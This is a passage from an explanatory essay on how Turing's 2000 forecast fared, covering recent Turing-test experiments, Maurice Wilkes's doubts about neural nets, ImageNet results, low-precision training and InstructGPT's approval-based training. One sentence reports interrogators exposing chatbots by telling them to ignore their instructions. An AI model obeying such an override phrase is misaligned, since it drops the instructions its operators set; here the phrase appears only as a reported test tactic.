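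ELIZA's score shows how low Turing's threshold is. A program from the 1960s won 20 of its 73 games against Prolific users, less than three percentage points short of his target, and with so few games the shortfall could be luck. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Nobody in 2000 had met a polite chatbot often enough to reason like this. Turing's "average interrogator" changes over time, so a machine's score can rise or fall without any change in its program.

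The persona raises the question of whether the models won by superficial tricks. Jones and Bergen admit that style mattered. Interrogators cited it more often than anything else, and only 12 per cent of games included the kind of questions about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had imagined. But they point out that a machine cannot win half its games merely by seeming plausible, because each time it has to seem more human than an actual person. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Asking about the weather or human experiences helped least.

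### Longer games, another language and the remaining doubts

Five minutes is short when split between two partners, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific users and games of exactly fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The extra time helped interrogators identify ELIZA, whose win rate fell to 17 per cent, but not the newer programs. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent.

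An independent test in Finland makes the result harder to attribute to a lucky prompt or to American judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the machine to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions and added only a rule about length. Each judge questioned the model and a person, with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Even if all three undecided judges had guessed right, that would be 56 per cent, well under Turing's 70. Many judges mistakenly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and judgements based on language were wrong more often than right.

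Thirty-six games is a small sample, and neither experiment used the hardest conditions. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* proposes quizzing interrogators beforehand and paying them a bonus, and Jones and Bergen suggest experts, incentives and practice with feedback. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. These are good reasons not to say that a machine can pass for anyone, before any judge, for any length of time. They count less against the forecast, because Turing asked only for an average interrogator and five minutes.

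### Educated opinion

Turing also predicted that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. No test score can settle whether he was right, but what researchers wrote at the time suggests he was not. In *The Turing Test* (2000), a review of fifty years of debate, the cognitive scientist Robert French described a shift from the "unbridled optimism" of the 1960s to a recognition of the "immense difficulties" still ahead. French was describing scientists, while Turing had meant educated people generally, but the public is unlikely to have been more confident than the specialists.

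People now talk casually about what a chatbot thinks, but they can still expect an argument, even from the people who announced the successes. Warwick and Shah insist that the test was never one of human-level thinking. Jones and Bergen suggest that it measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen takes it as known that AI answers many questions faster and more accurately than people, "so the real issue isn't raw brainpower". In 1950 Turing had to argue that a machine might have any brainpower at all. Opinion has moved a long way towards him on the substance, but 26 years after his date people still dispute the word "thinking".

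### How late was the forecast?

If the forecast requires only that three judges in ten fail to identify the machine in open conversation, Goostman met it in 2014, 14 years late. Weintraub's program would have met it in 1991, nine years early, if a restricted topic and a ban on awkward questions were allowed. If short chats with one partner count, the forecast was met in 2023, 23 years late, when players of *Human or Not?* guessed correctly less than 70 per cent of the time.

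If the interrogator has to choose between a person and a machine, as in Turing's own sentence, the forecast came true in 2025, 25 years late, when Jones and Bergen demonstrated it. It may have become possible a little earlier, since GPT-4 was already passing for human in half its conversations with a single partner. With a good persona, it might have met the forecast against a person too.

Turing's more cautious radio forecast of 1952 pointed to 2052 at the earliest, and the machines beat that date by 27 years.

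## Did Wilkes's wider doubts about AI hold up?

Wilkes died in 2010, fifteen years before a machine met Turing's forecast in Turing's own format. Between 1967 and the early 2000s he gave other opinions on artificial intelligence, most of them complaints about exaggeration rather than arguments that machines could never think. The easiest to check are in a short paper on neural nets from his late eighties, where he set out two expectations about the technology, neither of which has held up.

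### The 1967 lecture

In his Turing Award lecture, *Computers Then and Now* (1967), Wilkes warned engineers about copying animals, but he was specifically discussing factory assembly. Several groups had started projects in which computers handled objects, mostly because they were interested in artificial intelligence. Wilkes was interested in factories, where machines already made components automatically but people still put them together. He thought the artificial intelligence approach "may not be altogether the right one" for designing assembly devices. He argued that animals and machines differ in their materials and working principles, and that engineers who imitated animals had usually gone wrong, as with flapping-wing aircraft. He expected rows of handling machines beside a computer-controlled belt, more like machine tools than fingers and thumbs.

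This was good advice for factories, where the machines that place components on circuit boards today look nothing like hands. It would have been worse advice for AI as a whole, because neural nets began as a model of nerve cells, though their designers have dropped the resemblance whenever it didn't help.

The lecture ended more hopefully. Wilkes called the computers of 1967 "woefully inefficient" at recognising two-dimensional patterns, such as written characters, and hoped that machines that do many operations at once would do better. He would not exclude "some big conceptual breakthrough in pattern recognition" that would revolutionise computing. Something very like it happened 45 years later, on highly parallel chips. Wilkes had not predicted the breakthrough, only declined to rule it out, but his view in 1967 was closer to the truth than his view in 2001.

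### Excesses and timescales

On 1 October 1997 Wilkes spoke after a dinner in Turing's honour at King's College, Cambridge. Bentley wrote the speech down in *Maurice Wilkes on Alan Turing*. By this account, Wilkes had been thrilled by Turing's 1950 paper and wished that Turing had lived to return to the question. He conceded of the writing on artificial intelligence that "Not all of it is nonsense", and supposed that Turing might have restrained some of the excesses. The wording may not be exact, since Bentley's text of another passage differs from the version in *The Relics Project*, by Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology. The department also reports that Wilkes called himself the first "professional" in the field because of his 1953 paper.

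Wilkes had long been impatient with excessive enthusiasm. In 1951 he compared the public's delight in electronic brains to its interest in performing animals, an idea he took from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Neither remark is about what a digital computer can or cannot do.

In the published excerpts of a 2009 interview, Anderson's *An Interview with Maurice Wilkes*, Wilkes, then 96, said that the pioneers of computing had "great vision" but "could have no idea of timescale", partly because they could not foresee semiconductors. The excerpts do not mention artificial intelligence, but this remark bears on all his forecasts.

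He had already admitted to one such mistake in *Computers Then and Now—Part 2* (Wilkes, 1996), where he recalled a 1964 article in which he tried to describe the technology of 1984. He had expected an international computer network that carried messages. He had also assumed that long-distance lines would stay scarce for at least twenty years, so that callers would pay extra to send an undistorted voice to a loved one abroad. He called this "an utterly false prediction" and said he had learned his lesson about predicting the future. Five years later he again underestimated what would happen when something scarce became cheap.

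### Training as curve fitting

The publication list in the University of Cambridge's *Professor Sir Maurice V. Wilkes FRS FREng* dates *A Personal Revisitation of Neural Nets* to October 2001, but the archived text is dated 1 November 2002. The text opens with comic verse in which someone who writes a good ordinary program gets due credit, while someone who writes a neural net gets "a much inflated credit" and people exclaim at the brain.

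Wilkes had known about neural nets for decades. He saw early work on them at MIT in the late 1960s, before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simple nets of the time could not compute certain functions, such as exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In January 1990 he heard European experts promote neural nets for speech at a company laboratory in Nuremberg. He decided that conventional methods did better and that he could forget about neural nets "at any rate for the time being". When he assessed artificial intelligence in 1992, he had recently considered and set aside the method that would later be used to win the imitation game.

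Wilkes's account of how neural nets learn is clear and mostly still correct. A person first classifies a set of examples, such as images of handwritten digits. A training program then adjusts the net's numbers in small steps to reduce a measure of its error. Someone then tests the net on new examples of the same kind. Wilkes compared this to fitting a curve by least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors.

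The simplest case has one adjustable number, *w*, and a line *y* = *wx* that should pass near the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). The squared error is

*E* = (2 − *w*)² + (3 − 2*w*)²,

and its slope is 10*w* − 16. Start at *w* = 0 and repeatedly move *w* against the slope by 0.05 times its size. The value goes to 0.8, then 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and closes in on 1.6, where the error is smallest. The line still misses both points slightly, because no single *w* fits both. A neural net does the same with a much more flexible curve and far more numbers, and the error may have several low points, so training can settle in a poor one. Wilkes mentioned this risk, and added that designing a net was "an art rather than a science".

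The comparison explains how the numbers get their values but doesn't limit what the finished curve can do, and Wilkes didn't claim that it did. He wrote that he was judging neural nets only as a tool for software engineers, and that their importance for the philosophical study of machine learning was "not in doubt".

### The post office

Wilkes asked the people he consulted for examples of neural nets that had proved useful in science or industry. They named several but could give no details. More than one said the US Postal Service read handwritten Zip codes with a neural net, and Wilkes looked up the papers.

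Wilkes had imagined somebody putting an envelope under a scanner and seeing the Zip code appear on a screen. The neural net built by Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories did less than that. It could read Zip codes with useful accuracy, but another organisation had already found the codes on the envelopes and cut them out.

The full postal system tried to print a bar code that would take a letter all the way to the right postman. It located the address, read what it could and checked the result against a national file of valid addresses. If this failed, it sent a picture of the envelope to a human operator elsewhere, who typed in what was missing. A rejected letter only took extra labour, while a wrong bar code could send a letter across the country, so the designers could set a high confidence threshold for accepting a reading. The system read printed addresses well but did badly with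 handwritten ones, which made up 60 per cent of the load. An upgrade that began in 1996 gave it three modules for handwritten digits and two for words.

One of the three digit modules used the Bell Laboratories net. Wilkes concluded that neural nets had won "a small but honourable niche" in fair competition, but he saw no sign that they would take over reading whole envelopes. He suspected that the same was true in other fields, though he admitted he had followed up only this one.

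It was a sensible way to test a fashionable claim. But his sources on the post office dated from 1988, 1989 and 1997, and he missed a stronger example. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues had described a system built around neural nets that was already reading several million bank cheques a day. The system also learned to divide a line of writing into characters, which was closer to the central role that Wilkes saw no sign of.

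### Two expectations

Wilkes thought it impossible to assess how far neural nets would go, but he wrote that progress was "not likely to be rapid" and that there were no signs that neural nets would "dominate the field of character and scene recognition to the exclusion of other methods".

Both seemed right for about ten years, until the 2012 round of the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs label photographs using 1,000 categories. A program may offer five labels for each picture, and its top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five are wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural net, now usually called AlexNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives its official top-5 error as 16.4 per cent with the supplied training pictures and 15.3 per cent with extra ones, compared with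 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. Even without the extra pictures, AlexNet made 37 per cent fewer errors than the runner-up.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates before and after, and a rate of about 5 per cent for a trained person.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
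| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

Every winner in the table from 2012 on is a neural net. In five years the error fell to about a seventh of AlexNet's, and the organisers retired the classification contest because it had little left to measure. Choosing from 1,000 labels is the kind of task Wilkes had in mind, though beating a person at it is not the same as understanding a scene.

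Wilkes's expectation of slow progress was therefore right for about a decade and badly wrong after that. He didn't say how long progress would be slow, so he deserves some credit for that decade. He was wrong to doubt that neural nets would become dominant. They are now the standard method for reading handwriting and recognising scenes, and general-purpose chatbots do both from a photograph. Other methods still have supporting roles. For example, a postal system still needs a list of valid addresses, but a neural net reads the handwriting.

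Other researchers had similar doubts. In a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet team recalled that most vision researchers had thought vision systems needed to be carefully designed by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural net gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Wilkes reported a similar argument that neural nets offer only the second-best solution to a problem, because if a net works with almost no human knowledge of the task, a method with more such knowledge should work better. The AlexNet team answered that hand-designed methods do not scale as well, and that with enough data and computation "learning beats programming" on complicated tasks with many noisy cues.

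Training examples and computing power had both become much more plentiful since Wilkes wrote. Earlier collections of labelled pictures held tens of thousands of images, while the contest supplied 1.2 million. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and the team trained it on two graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each. Together the cards had 96 times the memory of one of the recognition processors in Wilkes's postal system. Training took five or six days, within the range of minutes to days that Wilkes had given for the nets of his time, but it involved far more computation.

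Wilkes had most of the information he needed to predict this. He wrote that neural nets were "very hungry for computation" and that cheaper computing had helped to revive them around 1980, but he did not ask what another twenty years of cheaper computing would do.

AlexNet is also relevant to his 1967 advice about animals. Its designers replaced the usual formula for a neuron's output with a cruder one, which gives zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, because nets trained several times faster that way. But they kept one idea from biology by having active units damp their neighbours, which cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points.

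### Digital chips and the analog brain

Novak answered the analog-brain argument by saying that digital machines are more precise than analog ones, which had been the usual view since the 1950s. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) describes a 1953 textbook in which the computer builders Andrew and Kathleen Booth noted that an analog machine could hardly keep its errors below one part in a hundred, while a digital machine could manage one in ten million. The Booths thought this mattered because small rounding errors accumulate over thousands of repeated calculations.

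Today's AI developers give up most of that precision. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, it did most of the multiplication with eight-bit numbers. The format it used has only eight values from 1 up to 2, spaced 0.125 apart, so the computer stores 1.40 as 1.375. An analog component that was steady to two digits would do better over that range. DeepSeek kept running totals and some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of what 16-bit numbers gave. Low precision works partly because each result is the sum of many products, and their rounding errors tend to cancel.

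So machines needed neither fine precision nor analog hardware to act intelligently. Digital machines can win the imitation game against real people. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system also solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, within the time allowed to the human contestants. The official coordinators marked its proofs. If the claim is that digital machines cannot act intelligently, one good counterexample refutes it, and there are now many.

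These successes don't show that a digital machine can simulate a brain, because none of these systems was designed to. AlexNet had 650,000 artificial neurons, each of which computed a simple sum and output a number. It had no spikes or chemistry, and nobody copied its connections from a living brain. Language models, which learn to predict text, aren't copies of a brain either. The analog-brain argument could still be right about simulation, though Novak's objections remain. But it can no longer support a conclusion about what digital machines can do.

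### Learning by approval

In 1951 Wilkes described a generalised learning programme that would learn from an operator's approval. Within a year, a student he supervised had written a very small one. Of the ideas in Wilkes's early writing, this is the closest to current practice.

Anthony Oettinger, a visiting graduate from Harvard, wrote two learning programs for EDSAC. The first learned which shops stocked which items, and Oettinger argued that it could pass a version of Turing's game limited to a single question about where to find an item. The second took in a number and replied with another, and a person then sent a third number to approve or disapprove, which strengthened or weakened the program's habits. Random fluctuations let it try new responses, and a gradual decay let it forget old ones. This second program may have grown out of Wilkes's article, but Oettinger could have taken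 the idea from Turing's paper, which Wilkes had shown him by October 1951. According to Mendon-Plasek, Oettinger called the final write-up "somewhat pessimistic" and had hoped for better results.

Seventy years later approval became a standard part of training chatbots. An early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 from its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had already learned to predict the next word from hundreds of billions of words of text. OpenAI hired about 40 people, who wrote some model answers and then ranked several of the machine's answers to the same request. From these rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate neural net that gives each answer a score *r*. It treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

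1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

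InstructGPT's training does resemble Wilkes's scheme. In both, a person judges typed answers without writing rules for producing them, and the machine changes so that its answers win more approval. But Wilkes imagined an operator teaching the machine a subject from scratch, whereas InstructGPT had acquired most of its knowledge from text before anyone approved of anything, and the approvals mainly taught it how to use that knowledge. Wilkes's scheme also has no reward model, which stands in for the human judges because they could never rate answers fast enough. InstructGPT's training changes the numbers in its neural network, while Wilkes had expected the machine to rewrite its own instructions. He described what such a programme should achieve and left the method open, so he did not predict this method.

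Wilkes was right that great progress would require much bigger machines. EDSAC had 3,000 valves, and Jones notes that in its early days it usually ran for only minutes between failures. GPT-3's parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fill 2.8 trillion bits, about 17 million times the capacity of the Manchester machine of 1950. Wilkes also expected the bigger machines to keep using simple operations like EDSAC's, and AI chips do spend most of their time multiplying and adding. They carry out thousands of these operations at once, though, which he did not foresee in 1951 but was hoping for by 1967.
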